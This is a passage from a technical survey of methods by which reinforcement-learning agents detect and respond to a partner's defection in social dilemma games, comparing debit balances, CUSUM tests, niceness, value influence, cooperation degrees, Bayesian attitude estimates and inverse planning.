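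Unlike the CUSUM, the debit balance has no floor at zero. It also lacks the CUSUM's downward drift, which matters at least as much. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) note in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that the average ℓ is negative before the change and positive after it. The CUSUM total therefore keeps falling back towards zero while the partner is honest. An honest partner's debits average zero, so nothing pulls its balance back down after a run of unlucky errors.

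A CUSUM can therefore make false alarms rarer with much less added delay than a total that has a floor but no downward drift. With a CUSUM, a threshold of log γ gives an average of at least γ steps before a false alarm, and the delay in detecting a real change is roughly proportional to log γ. Raising that minimum average from 500 steps to 5,000 means raising the threshold from 6.2 to 8.5, which lengthens the delay by about 37%. Without the downward drift, the average time to a false alarm grows only with the square of the threshold, so making false alarms ten times rarer requires a threshold about 3.2 times as high and lets a thief take about 3.2 times as much before punishment.

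Xie and colleagues illustrate the CUSUM with noisy data whose average rises from 0 to 0.1 at step 500. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, so the change is too small to see by eye, but a CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detects it after 60 steps. Lowering the threshold to 1 causes a false alarm at step 112. Adding up observations works well for finding small, steady shifts, so it is risky when the estimates are biased, because a steady error in the agent's debits has the same effect on the balance as a partner who steals a little all the time.

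Quality engineers often subtract a fixed allowance from each observation. If the agent's bias is at most 0.01, subtracting 0.02 from every debit makes an honest partner's balance drift downward, while a theft still adds 1.08. But if the agent's estimates turned out to be unbiased, it would overlook gains of up to 0.02 per step, or 10 points over a game.

### Credit from blunders

If the debit has no floor, a partner's mistakes offset its later thefts. Cooperative players in Coins score about 0.136 points per step. If Red steps the wrong way while heading for its own coin, it arrives about two steps late, so the debit for that mistake is about −0.27. Four such mistakes cancel the debit for one stolen coin.

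Suppose T is 2, and Red makes eight wrong steps and then steals four coins. The table leaves out any punishment steps between the thefts.

| Event | Change | Balance without a floor | Balance with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight wrong steps | −2.2 | −2.2 | 0 |
| First theft | +1.1 | −1.1 | 1.1 |
| Second theft | +1.1 | 0 | 2.2, so Blue punishes and resets |
| Third theft | +1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Fourth theft | +1.1 | 2.2, so Blue punishes and resets | 2.2, so Blue punishes and resets |

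Blue loses 2 points with every stolen coin and gained nothing from Red's wrong steps, so the credit isn't justified just because, after two thefts, Red is no better off than if it had followed the reference policy throughout. The credit also weakens the incentive to cooperate, because Red still gains from its next theft and faces no immediate punishment for it.

The switching rule of Morri and colleagues has a floor, unlike the debit balance. If we added a floor to the balance without also subtracting an allowance, errors in the partner's favour would no longer fully offset errors against it. In the earlier example with T at 2, the chance of punishing an honest partner would rise from 20% to roughly 40%.

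### Guarantees for the whole game

Gauthier and colleagues limit false alarms over a game of any length by treating the test as a series of bets. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets in every round that a player could have earned more with some other action. If the player is in fact doing as well as it can, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance that the gambler's total ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. The observer can therefore check the total after every round and raise an alarm if it reaches 100.

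This protection can make detection slow. Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1 and the rounds are independent. If the player's choices lower its payoff by 0.5 per round compared with the better action, Gauthier and colleagues' upper bound on the average detection time is about 340 rounds. If they lower it by 0.1, the bound is about 10,400 rounds, far longer than a game of Coins. Actual detection may be faster.

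*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) uses similar bets to sustain cooperation. Players agree to choose actions at random with certain probabilities, watch each other's choices, and switch permanently to punishment when a test rejects the hypothesis that the partner is keeping to the agreement. If the test stays valid at every round, the players can keep the chance of ever punishing a cooperator below a chosen level. But the result covers only partners who deviate in the same way throughout the game. A partner who starts deviating late is harder to catch, because the gambler's wealth shrinks during a long honest period and must recover before the test can reject.

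Capitaine and colleagues also analyse a version that divides the game into blocks and tests each block separately. This version deters partners who change their behaviour, but it no longer limits the risk of false punishment over the whole game. If each block carried a 1% risk, an honest partner would have a 63% chance of being punished within 100 blocks.

An agent could bet on debits in the same way, but the guarantee would hold only if an honest partner's debits averaged zero or less. With a bias of 0.01, the bets would make money on average even against a partner who never stole.

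## Should the test count what the partner gains or what the agent loses?

The debit measures the partner's gain, which the agent needs to know to set a punishment. But as a test of cooperation, the debit misses some harmful acts and counts some harmless ones against the partner.

Suppose Coins had an extra action that let Red destroy a blue coin without collecting it. Red would gain nothing, so the debit would be zero, and Red could destroy every blue coin without Blue retaliating. If Red also lost a point each time, the debit would be −1, and Red would earn credit towards a later theft. Zapping in CleanUp-Lite can work this way because, as Morri and colleagues point out, it may also hurt the player who zaps.

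The opposite mistake can happen when the partner plays its own part better than the reference policy, which is only the best policy the agent found in training. Suppose the reference policy sometimes steps away from a red coin, and the real Red steps towards it. Red then arrives about two steps sooner, which gives a debit of about 0.27. With the threshold T at 2, Blue starts punishing Red after eight such steps. Yet Blue has probably gained from them too, because the next coin, which may be blue, can appear sooner.

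A perfect reference policy would eliminate this second mistake. Such a policy maximises the players' total reward, so no other action by Red can raise the total. If an action gives Red 1 point more than the prescribed one, Blue must lose at least 1 point, so every positive debit is a sign of harm. The destroyed coins would still be a problem, because an action can take 2 points from Blue without giving Red any.

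### Niceness

An agent can instead estimate how the partner's action changes its own expected reward. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call this the *niceness* of the action:

n(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*)

Q(*s*, *a*) is the reward the agent can expect from now on if the partner takes action *a* in state *s*. V(*s*) is the average of Q(*s*, *a*) over the partner's possible actions, weighted by how often the partner takes each one. Niceness is therefore an advantage, but measured in the agent's reward rather than the partner's. The baseline is the partner's current policy, so the agent doesn't need a cooperative reference policy.

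The niceness of a whole history is a sum in which older actions count for less:

N = Σ γᵗ⁻ⁱ n(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ)

Here *t* is the current step and γ is a number below 1 that sets how quickly the agent forgets. The agent applies the same estimate to its own actions to judge how nice it has been to its partner. In training, it loses reward in proportion to the squared difference between the two totals, so it learns to be about as nice as its partner. This works only if the game is symmetric, because the agent learns the estimate from the partner's side of the game and then uses it on its own side.

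Eccles and colleagues checked the niceness estimates over 100 games of Coins. The average was −0.35 when the partner took the agent's coin, and close to zero when it took its own coin (−0.004) or no coin (0.007). In a game they show in detail, the estimates were also lowest for steps that brought the partner closer to the agent's coin. The debit for such a step is about zero, but niceness depends on what this partner usually does next, so the agent can use it to anticipate the theft.

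The figure for theft looks small, given that the agent loses 2 points when the partner steals a coin. This is probably because the agent already expected the theft. If a partner standing next to the coin takes it 80% of the time, V already includes a loss of 1.6 points, and the theft itself adds only 0.4. Errors in the network may also contribute.

In Coins, the agent and a selfish learner together did better than two selfish learners, but they didn't reach the near-perfect cooperation that approximate Markov tit-for-tat had achieved. Poor estimates can't fully explain this, because Eccles and colleagues also tried a version that simply counted the partner's recent thefts, and it didn't reach that level either. They suspect that gradual matching gives a learning partner a less clear signal than switching between two distinct policies.

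### When theft becomes the baseline

If the estimates are exact, a partner's average niceness is zero in every state, however it behaves:

Σ π₂(*a* | *s*) n(*s*, *a*) = Σ π₂(*a* | *s*) Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*) = 0

This follows from the definition, because V is the average of Q under the partner's policy π₂. A partner that steals every coin has the same average niceness as one that never steals. The figures from Coins fit this pattern, with one theft at −0.35 cancelling out 50 uneventful steps at 0.007 each. Niceness measures whether the partner is behaving better or worse than usual, so an agent with fully up-to-date estimates would stop objecting to a consistent thief.

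Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, use a similar estimate but delay the updates. Their agent, the Reciprocator, computes the partner's *value influence*:

VI = Q₁(*s*, *a*₁, *a*₂) − Σ π₂(*a*₂′) Q₁(*s*, *a*₁, *a*₂′)

Q₁ is the agent's Q-value, *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the actions that the agent and the partner took, and the sum runs over every action *a*₂′ that the partner might have taken. The agent then updates an influence balance:

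Bₜ = Bₜ₋₁ + VI(partner on agent) − VI(agent on partner)

Zhou and colleagues took the idea of a running balance from the debit, but in their version a negative balance is the bad sign. During training, the agent receives extra reward for hurting the partner while the balance is negative and for helping the partner while it is positive. The last term lets a returned harm or favour cancel the original. If Red's theft has an influence of −2 on Blue, and Blue's retaliation has an influence of −2 on Red, the balance returns to zero. An unreturned favour also lowers the balance. If Blue helps Red by 1 point and Red does nothing, Red's balance falls to −1.

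The Reciprocator learns its baseline from several past batches of games, so a partner can't shift it at once by changing its behaviour, but the baseline still shifts eventually. When a Reciprocator played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a selfish learner, its rate of cooperation rose and fell in cycles. Zhou and colleagues explain that as the learner's moves became predictable, the learner's influence fell to zero. The Reciprocator then had little reason to reciprocate and began to exploit the learner, until the learner's defections and the Reciprocator's harmful influence started the cycle again. In Coins, however, two Reciprocators learned to collect coins of their own colours.

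The same baseline has a stranger effect when the agent uses it to hand out rewards. The agent in Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, gives each partner a share of its own reward. With one partner, the share is

w = [Q₁(*s*, *a*₁, *a*₂) − Σ π̂₂(*a*₂′) Q₁(*s*, *a*₁, *a*₂′)] / (max Q₁ − min Q₁)

where π̂₂ is the agent's prediction of the partner's policy. The maximum and minimum are over the partner's possible actions, and the agent replaces negative shares with zero. Dividing by the range removes the stakes, so a small favour can earn as large a share as a big one.

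Kong and colleagues work out the formula for games with two actions. If the agent expects the partner to cooperate with probability θ, it gives the partner a share 1 − θ of its reward when the partner cooperates. When the partner defects, the formula produces a negative share, −θ, so the agent gives nothing. If the prediction is right, the average share is θ(1 − θ). A partner that cooperates half the time receives 25% of the agent's reward, one that cooperates 93% of the time receives 6.5%, and one that always cooperates receives nothing.

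The agent did better than this in a test with three scripted partners in Cleanup, a larger game of the same kind as CleanUp-Lite. One partner always cleaned, one always went for apples and one acted at random. The agent told them apart and gave the cleaner a larger share than the apple-picker, although perfect predictions would have reduced the cleaner's share to zero. This was probably because its predictions were biased. The network that predicts the partner's actions learns from the agent's own rewards, so it may partly predict what the agent would do in the partner's place. If the agent would rather pick apples, it would keep predicting too little cleaning from a partner that cleans, and the partner's actions would keep turning out better for the agent than predicted.

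Kong and colleagues also tried a baseline that treats all of the partner's actions as equally likely. Learning was only slightly slower and the results slightly worse, but in Coins the average share given away rose from 0.22 to 0.34, which they consider wasteful. However, an agent with this baseline also keeps rewarding a partner whose cooperation has become routine.

### Baselines that don't depend on the partner's habits

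In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) judge harm by a standard that a partner can't change by stealing habitually. They train a network to choose the partner actions that would most reduce the agent's immediate reward. The training objective also rewards the network, with weight β, for spreading its choices across actions. If training succeeds, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(−*r*/β), where *r* is the agent's reward when the partner takes that action. They count an action as defection if the network gives it a probability above 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of actions available.

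The agent fines its partner for defections, giving up some of its own reward to do so. Two such agents earned a total of 24.6 points in Coins, compared with 0.01 without the network, so the estimates clearly mattered. But this network uses only the agent's immediate reward, so it would miss the aggressive shot in Pong. It can also classify a failure to help as defection. Suppose one of the partner's four actions gives the agent a point and the other three don't affect it. With β at 1, each of the three neutral actions has a probability of 0.30, which is above the limit of 0.25, so all three count as defections.

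Morri and colleagues, whose switching rule also measures the agent's loss, use a cooperative baseline:

δ = Σ π₁ᶜ(*a*₂′) Q₁ᶜ(*s*, *a*₁, *a*₂′) − Q₁ᶜ(*s*, *a*₁, *a*₂)

Here π₁ᶜ is the agent's own cooperative policy. The value Q₁ᶜ includes both the agent's own reward and an estimate of the partner's welfare. Because that estimate doesn't depend on the action the partner actually took, it cancels in the subtraction, and δ measures only the agent's loss. A partner that steals consistently keeps adding to the total. But the agent again needs a good cooperative policy, and the partner's role must be similar enough to the agent's for that policy to make sense in the partner's position.

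Another line of work records how well the agent has been doing without asking who was responsible. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, train an agent with this adjusted advantage:

A* = A₁(*t*) + βγ A₂(*t*) Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(*k*)

A₁ and A₂ are the two players' advantages, the sum runs over earlier steps *k*, and β here sets the weight of the added term. Training makes actions that benefit the partner more likely if the agent has been doing better than expected, and less likely if it has been doing worse. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the result was close to tit-for-tat. But A₁ depends on both players' actions, so a poor move by Blue lowers the sum just as harm from Red would.

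*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to language models. It starts several games from the same random seed and compares the agent's reward in each game with its average reward in the others. This removes the luck of the starting position but still doesn't separate the partner's contribution to the reward from the agent's.

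### Four acts compared

The table applies these tests to four acts with invented payoffs. Red steals Blue's coin (theft), destroys it (spite), blunders into Blue's path and delays both players (clumsiness), or makes a long detour to let Blue pass (costly help). The second and third columns give the change in each player's expected reward compared with the action a perfect reference policy would take. Bold numbers count against Red.

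The last two columns give the niceness of each act for two different Reds. The honest one takes the prescribed action 90% of the time, and the habitual thief steals 90% of the time. In both cases the other four actions have a probability of 2.5% each.

| Act | Change for Red | Change for Blue | Debit | Blue's loss (δ) | Niceness, honest Red | Niceness, habitual thief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
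| Theft | +1 | −2 | **1** | **2** | **−1.9** | **−0.15** |
| Spite | 0 | −2 | 0 | **2** | **−1.9** | **−0.15** |
| Clumsiness | −1 | −1 | −1 | **1** | **−0.9** | 0.85 |
| Costly help | −2 | +1 | −2 | −1 | 1.1 | 2.85 |

The debit flags only theft. Blue's loss flags theft, spite and clumsiness, so an agent that uses it will catch a spiteful partner but also punish honest mistakes. Value influence gives the same figures as niceness here, because Blue's own action is the same throughout. With β at 1, Tang and colleagues' test flags theft and spite (0.39 each, against a limit of 0.2) but not clumsiness (0.14). With β at 10, it narrowly flags clumsiness too.

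The thief's column shows how much the baseline matters. Theft barely registers, and a clumsy move that loses Blue a point counts as a kindness because Red usually harms Blue more. Under Kong and colleagues' formula, Blue would give this Red 28% of its reward for that move.

In the table, Red loses more by helping than Blue gains. If Blue gained more than Red lost, a policy that maximises the total would already include helping, and Red would incur a debit for the effort it saved if it didn't help. In CleanUp-Lite, for example, a player that skips its turn at the river to pick apples could incur a debit without doing anything directly to its partner.

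Researchers tried most of these methods on Coins, but results from that game can't show which kind of test is better, because every theft both profits the thief and harms the victim. The same is true of every point scored in the modified Pong. A fair comparison would need a game in which players can hurt each other without profiting, and it would have to change only the measure and keep the agent's response the same.

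If an agent only wants to deter selfish partners, the two measures may lead to similar results. With a perfect reference policy, Blue's loss is never smaller than Red's gain, so a punishment that takes more from Red than Blue lost is always large enough, though it may be harsher than necessary. The choice matters more when the partner is hostile or incompetent. An agent that kept both measures could tell theft from the spite in the table, because only the thief gains. But if Red also lost a point by acting out of spite, and Blue lost only one, the payoffs would be the same as for clumsiness, and Blue would have to work out what Red was trying to do.

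## Can cooperation be measured as a matter of degree?

An agent that switches between cooperating and punishing has only two ways to treat a partner, but many partners cooperate only partly, such as a Red that takes one blue coin in five. The agent could instead estimate how cooperative its partner is and cooperate to about the same degree.

### The weight a partner gives to the agent's payoff

Damer and Gini (2008), in *A Minimally Constrained Environment for the Study of Cooperation*, tried to measure cooperation as a matter of degree in a setting where the same two players face a new game every round. A program generates each game with 16 moves per player and draws the payoffs at random between 0 and 1. Both players see the full table of payoffs and choose their moves at the same time. The moves have no labels, and because no game is repeated, the agent can't look up how its partner played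 the same game before.

What carries over from one game to the next is the partner's *attitude*, the weight it gives to the agent's payoff. A player with attitude *a* acts as if its payoff were

own payoff + *a* × other player's payoff

An attitude of 0 means indifference to the partner's payoff, 1 means caring about both payoffs equally, and −1 means hostility. Each player uses these attitudes to adjust both sides' payoffs, then plays a Nash equilibrium of the adjusted game, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only its own. In simulations, two players with positive attitudes earned more points under the original payoffs than two indifferent ones.

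The agent can't just ask for its partner's attitude, because an indifferent player gains by claiming a positive one. It has to infer the attitude from the partner's moves, which also depend on what the partner believes about the agent's attitude and on which equilibrium the partner picks (a game of this size has about eight). Damer and Gini estimate all three together with a particle filter, a method that tracks many guesses at once:

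1. The agent starts with 200 random guesses, called particles. Each consists of an attitude, a belief and a way of picking an equilibrium.
2. For each guess, it solves the adjusted game, which gives a probability for every move the partner might make.
3. After seeing the partner's move, it draws 200 new guesses from the old ones, favouring those that gave the move a high probability.
4. It shifts each guess slightly at random, so that they don't all collapse onto one value. The shifts get smaller as the predictions improve.
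5. It takes the average attitude as its estimate, and plays the next game with an attitude 0.1 higher than that.

Over 1,000 games with the same partner, the agent reliably identified the partner's attitude and belief. Shrinking the shifts mattered, because with fixed-size shifts the error never fell far below 0.2. The agent usually also worked out how the partner picked equilibria, but failed when the partner was hostile and expected hostility, because hostile players make their moves hard to predict.

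### How much one game can reveal

The constant supply of new games makes the attitude much easier to estimate, because each new trade-off can narrow the range of likely values. If the partner gives up 0.3 points to save the agent 0.6, its attitude is probably at least 0.5. If it later takes an extra 0.2 points even though the agent loses 0.3, its attitude is probably below 0.67.

A game with fixed payoffs may offer only one trade-off. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player with attitude *a* who expects cooperation gets an adjusted payoff of 3 + 3*a* from cooperating and 5 from defecting, so it cooperates only if *a* is above 2/3. Damer and Gini point out that a partner with an attitude of 0.5, which they consider quite cooperative, would therefore look the same as a hostile one.

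That threshold depends on what the partner expects. A partner who expects defection compares 5*a* for cooperating with 1 + *a* for defecting, and cooperates if *a* is above 1/4. An agent that is wrong about its partner's expectations can therefore misjudge the partner's attitude, which is why Damer and Gini's particles include a belief.

Coins has a similar threshold. The victim of a theft loses twice what the thief gains, so if we ignore the effect on later coins, a player steals whenever its attitude is below 1/2 and never steals when it is above. Partners with attitudes of 0 and 0.4 would both steal every coin they could, and partners with attitudes of 0.6 and 1 would steal none. The agent could tell the partners in each pair apart only if they made more mistakes when the choice was close.

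### Placing a partner between two policies

Wang and colleagues rate a partner's behavior on a scale that runs from a defecting policy to a cooperative one. The scale doesn't measure how much the partner cares. They designed it for games in which the agent sees images of the board but can't directly observe its partner's actions or rewards.

The experiments used two games. In Apple-Pear, the board holds one apple and one pear. Blue gets 1 point for the apple and 0.5 for the pear, Red gets the reverse, and a player loses 0.01 points for every step. If both players reach a fruit together, each gets half of what it would have earned alone. A cooperative player leaves the fruit that the other player values more, while a defecting player takes both whenever the points outweigh the steps needed. The second game, Fruit Gathering, is the apple-gathering game of Leibo and colleagues. Each apple is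 worth 1 point and grows back after 40 frames. Players can fire beams at each other, and a player hit twice is out of the game for 20 frames. Defecting players fire often, and cooperative players rarely do.

Wang and colleagues trained the cooperative and defecting baseline policies by changing the rewards. In Fruit Gathering, each learner received its own reward plus the other's reward multiplied by a weight. A weight of 0 produced the defecting policy and a weight of 0.5 the cooperative one. In Apple-Pear, a single program controlled both players and maximised a weighted sum of their rewards. Equal weights produced cooperative policies, and a split of 0.75 to 0.25 produced a defecting policy for the player with the larger weight. They avoided a weight of 0 in this game because the player given that weight would learn to avoid all fruit, which would also distort what the other player learned.

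Training a separate policy for every degree of cooperation would take too long, so they mixed the two baselines:

π_w = *w* π_c + (1 − *w*) π_d

A player's cooperation degree, *w*, is the weight it gives to a cooperative policy, π_c, with the remaining weight on a defecting policy, π_d. If the cooperative policy steps towards the other player's fruit with probability 0.1 and the defecting policy does so with probability 0.9, a player with *w* = 0.75 does so with probability 0.3. Wang and colleagues tested every pairing of degrees, in steps of 0.1. Against a given partner, a player earned more as its own degree fell, but the two players together earned most when both degrees were high.

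The detector is a neural network that takes a sequence of board images and outputs a number between 0 and 1. It has two branches that share their first layers. One is recurrent, meaning it carries information forward from earlier images, and it estimates how likely the partner is to be following the cooperative policy. The other is an autoencoder, which compresses each image and then reconstructs it. Having to reconstruct the images forces the shared layers to pick out useful features of the board, and Wang and colleagues found that the autoencoder also made training faster and steadier.

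One study trained a network only on partners that cooperated fully (labelled 1) or defected fully (labelled 0), then tested it on partners whose degree of cooperation ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. In both games, Apple-Pear and Fruit Gathering, the network's average output rose almost linearly with the true degree. It needed 3 to 8 images in Apple-Pear and 40 to 70 in Fruit Gathering.

The output also varied with the agent's own policy, which makes sense because the agent's behaviour affects what its partner has a chance to do. For example, a partner that the agent keeps knocking out of the game has less time to fire. Wang and colleagues correct for this by fitting a separate straight line for each of the agent's policies. During play, the agent uses the line for the policy closest to its current one.

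### Matching the partner's degree

A single output may be wrong, so in Fruit Gathering the agent smooths its estimate over time, keeping 98% of the previous estimate at each step and adding 2% of the new output. In Apple-Pear, it uses the latest output unchanged. The agent then plays the mixture whose degree of cooperation is slightly higher than its estimate.

If two defecting players copied each other's degree of cooperation exactly, they would defect forever. If each adds 0.1 to what it copies, they work their way up to cooperation, moving to 0.1, then 0.2, and so on, while a partner that never cooperates gets only the extra 0.1. But the addition has to be larger than any downward bias in the detector. If the estimates were 0.15 too low, two cooperative players would slide towards defection by 0.05 at a time.

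When two of these agents played each other, they reached full cooperation from every combination of starting policies, even when both began by defecting. In Apple-Pear this took only a few episodes. Wang and colleagues explain that a player close to its favourite fruit takes it whatever its policy, so a defecting player often looks cooperative. The agents therefore reached cooperation quickly partly because they mistook defection for cooperation. Fruit Gathering took longer because the agents became cooperative only once both were collecting apples without firing.

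Wang and colleagues also tested the agent with partners that alternated between the two baseline policies, switching every 50 to 200 episodes in Apple-Pear and every 100 to 500 steps in Fruit Gathering. The agent earned more than it would have by always cooperating, and the pair earned more than if the agent had always defected. But the partners switched on a fixed schedule regardless of what the agent did, and a player earns more against any given partner by cooperating less. An agent that always defected should therefore have earned more for itself.

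Detection got worse when the partner switched often. Suppose a partner in Fruit Gathering switches from full defection to full cooperation, and every output from then on is correct. Smoothing still means the estimate takes 34 steps to get halfway to the new level and 114 steps to get nine-tenths of the way. In practice the outputs lag too, because each one uses the last 50 images. A partner that switches every 100 steps would switch again before the estimate caught up.

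### Why the degree only ranks partners

The degree only ranks players by how cooperative they are, partly because a player mixes the two policies at every step, while a harmful act may take several steps. Suppose a theft takes three steps in a row that the defecting policy always takes and the cooperative policy never does. A player with a degree of 0.3 completes the theft 34% of the time (0.7³), and a player with a degree of 0.6 completes it 6% of the time (0.4³), so doubling the degree cuts thefts by about four-fifths. If the theft took only one step, doubling the degree would cut thefts by less than half, from 70% to 40%.

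A partner's score also depends on which policies are chosen as the ends of the scale. If Wang and colleagues had trained a more aggressive defecting policy, the same partner would have scored higher.

The detector can distort the spacing further, because it was trained to tell two policies apart rather than to measure a mixture of them. Suppose again that the cooperative policy makes a suspicious move 10% of the time and the defecting policy 90% of the time, and that an ideal detector outputs the exact probability that the partner is following the cooperative one. After a single move, its average output is 0.56 for a partner with a degree of 0.6 and 0.44 for one with a degree of 0.4. After 50 independent moves, the averages are about 0.87 and 0.13, because each output is usually close to 0 or 1. The nearly straight lines found in these two games may therefore not hold for other games or sequence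 lengths, and an agent in another game would have to check them again.

Grades for single actions can have the same problem. Tang and colleagues scale each fine by the severity of the defection. They calculate severity as the probability their network assigns to the action, divided by the probability it assigns to the most harmful action. They tested this in a public goods game, where players pay into a pool that grows and is then shared equally. Contributing nothing had a severity of 1, contributing 0.1 had 0.79, contributing 0.2 had 0.70, and contributing the full 1 had none. The order is right, but if severity were proportional to the amount withheld, the two partial contributions would have scored 0.9 and 0.8.

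### Updating the estimate with Bayes' rule

Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, also measures cooperation by the weight a partner gives to the agent's reward, but in Markov games. The partner maximises V₂ + βV₁, where V₂ is its own expected total reward, V₁ is the agent's, and β runs from 0 for full defection to 1 for full cooperation. Baumann allows degrees because full cooperation is often hard to reach, while partial cooperation can still leave both players much better off. Laws similarly forbid the most harmful acts without requiring people to help as much as they can.

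The agent starts with a probability distribution over β and updates it after each action *a* by the partner:

Pₜ₊₁(β) = P(*a* | β) Pₜ(β) / ∫ P(*a* | β′) Pₜ(β′) dβ′

P(*a* | β) is the probability that a partner with weight β would take that action, and the integral runs over all weights from 0 to 1. The agent then gives the partner's reward the same weight it estimates the partner gives the agent's reward, or slightly more.

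Finding P(*a* | β) is the hard part. If the game is symmetric and both players can see everything, Baumann suggests that the agent estimate it from its own action probabilities. The agent works out how likely it would be to take action *a* in the partner's place if its own weight were β.

For example, suppose the agent considers only three weights, 0, 0.5 and 1, and starts by treating them as equally likely. With these weights, the agent would steal a blue coin 90%, 50% and 10% of the time if it were next to one in Red's position. When Red steals a coin, their probabilities become 60%, 33% and 7%, so the average weight falls from 0.5 to 0.23. If Red leaves the next blue coin alone, the average returns to 0.5, but the agent is now surer of the middle weight, whose probability has risen to 58%.

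Harmless quirks in the partner's behavior may hardly change this method's estimate. If Red takes an unusual route to its own coin, for example, that action may be about equally unlikely at every weight. But the stand-in fails if the partner sees the game differently. Baumann warns that an agent that misunderstands the game, or its partner's understanding of it, could mistake cooperation for defection. For instance, a partner that can't see the agent's coin might block the way to it by accident.

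Baumann also suggests estimating β from the agent's recent rewards, by finding the value of β that would predict them. This requires the agent's expected reward to rise with β, which Baumann asserts but does not prove. In Coins, a partner that maximised exactly would behave the same at every β below about 1/2, so the agent could not tell from its rewards which of those values was right. Baumann ran no experiments with either estimate.

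### Partners that don't fit on the scale

Wang and colleagues tested their detector only on mixtures of the two policies it had learned from. Other partners could easily mislead it. In Fruit Gathering, the main cue is how often a player fires its beam. A partner that never fires but always grabs the apples nearest the agent would therefore probably look cooperative, and one that fires only after the agent has fired might look like a defector.

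A scale from 0 to 1 also cannot represent spite, unlike Damer and Gini's, which includes negative attitudes. But not every game reveals whether a player is spiteful or only selfish. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, simulated spiteful players, who valued their partner's losses, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They behaved almost identically to selfish players: two spiteful players defected together in every round, and two selfish players did so in 99.9% of rounds.

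One alternative is to describe the partner with several numbers. *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) studies a game that moves between a rich and a poor state. In each state, the agent estimates how likely its partner is to cooperate after the agent has cooperated and after it has defected. It then adopts the most likely set of four probabilities as its own strategy. The four probabilities distinguish a tit-for-tat partner from one that cooperates at random half the time, although both would have the same average against an agent that also cooperated half the time. The strategy resisted invasion by many fixed strategies, though its success depended on how the rich state recovered. But every move in this game is already labelled as cooperation or defection.

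Albarracin and colleagues also use four numbers, which they estimate with a particle filter like Damer and Gini's. Their agent predicts that the partner will cooperate with probability

σ(*c* × (*h* + *r f* + 5λ − *p* − 1))

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The four unknowns are the partner's general tendency to cooperate (*h*), its readiness to reciprocate (*r*), its consistency (*c*) and its concern for the agent's payoff (λ). The value of *f* is 1 if the agent cooperated in the round before and −1 if it defected, and *p* is the probability of cooperation that the partner expects from the agent.

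However, *h* and λ appear in this formula only as the sum *h* + 5λ. A partner with a tendency of 1 and a concern of 0.2 would behave exactly like one with a tendency of 0 and a concern of 0.4, so an agent could not tell them apart however long it played.

Better estimates also made little difference to how these agents behaved. With a cooperative partner, estimating the four numbers raised mutual cooperation from 46.9% to at most 52.8% of rounds. An agent that gave its partner's payoff a weight of 0.6 kept cooperating with a selfish partner and fell behind by about 5 points a round. Because this weight was fixed, the agent could not withdraw cooperation when its estimate of the partner fell.

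## How does inverse planning read an intention from a path?

To update its belief about a partner after a move, an agent needs to know how likely each kind of partner was to make that move. *Inverse planning* gets these probabilities from a planner. For each hypothesis about what the partner wants, the planner works out how someone who wanted that would play, including how likely they were to make the partner's move. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to shift its belief towards the hypotheses that made the move more likely.

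### Guessing a goal from a route

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, used the method to explain how people guess where someone is going. They assume that every step costs the walker something until it reaches its goal, so a sensible walker takes a short route. Walkers also make mistakes, so the planner chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's Q-value. At β = 0 it moves at random, and the higher β is, the more reliably it picks the best action. The observer then calculates

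P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

where P(goal) is the observer's belief before the walk and ∝ means "is proportional to".

In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through mazes with three marked goals, A, B and C, and rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes, a solid wall forced the dot to go around it to reach either A or B, so the detour didn't help people choose between them. In others, the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B. When the dot went around the wall instead of through the gap, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B.

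The same reasoning works in Coins. If a blue coin lies on Red's shortest route to a red coin and Red walks around it, the detour is good evidence that Red is cooperating. If no blue coin is nearby, the same steps aren't evidence either way.

Baker and colleagues also tried a simple rule, under which the goal is whatever the dot's last step brought it closer to. Its predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.96, compared with 0.97 for the best version of inverse planning. Most of the paths had only one sensible reading, which any reasonable method would find. The simple rule failed mainly in the mazes with a gap, at moments when the last few steps fitted both A and B but the earlier ones didn't. A high overall correlation is therefore weak evidence for inverse planning unless the test includes cases where simpler rules go wrong.

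The best version allowed the dot to change its goal on the way. A version with one fixed goal had a correlation of only 0.82 with people's judgments. When people had to say what the dot had been aiming for at earlier points in a finished path, the fixed-goal version's correlation fell to 0.57, while the changing-goal version's was 0.95.

An agent judging a partner must also choose whether to assume that the partner's intention can change. Suppose Red makes ten moves that are each twice as likely to come from a cooperative player as from a selfish one, then starts making moves that are twice as likely to come from a selfish player. Blue needs eleven of the new moves to conclude that Red is probably selfish if it assumes that Red's intention never changes, but only three if it allows a 5% chance of a change at every step.

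### Helping and hindering

A goal such as "reach square A" depends only on the walker, whereas a helpful or hostile intention depends on what someone else wants. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, represent such an intention by giving a player this reward:

ρ × (other player's expected reward) − (cost of own action)

A helper has a positive ρ and a hinderer has a negative one, much like the attitudes in Damer and Gini's model. To plan, the helper or hinderer must predict what the other player will do, so the observer runs one planner inside another.

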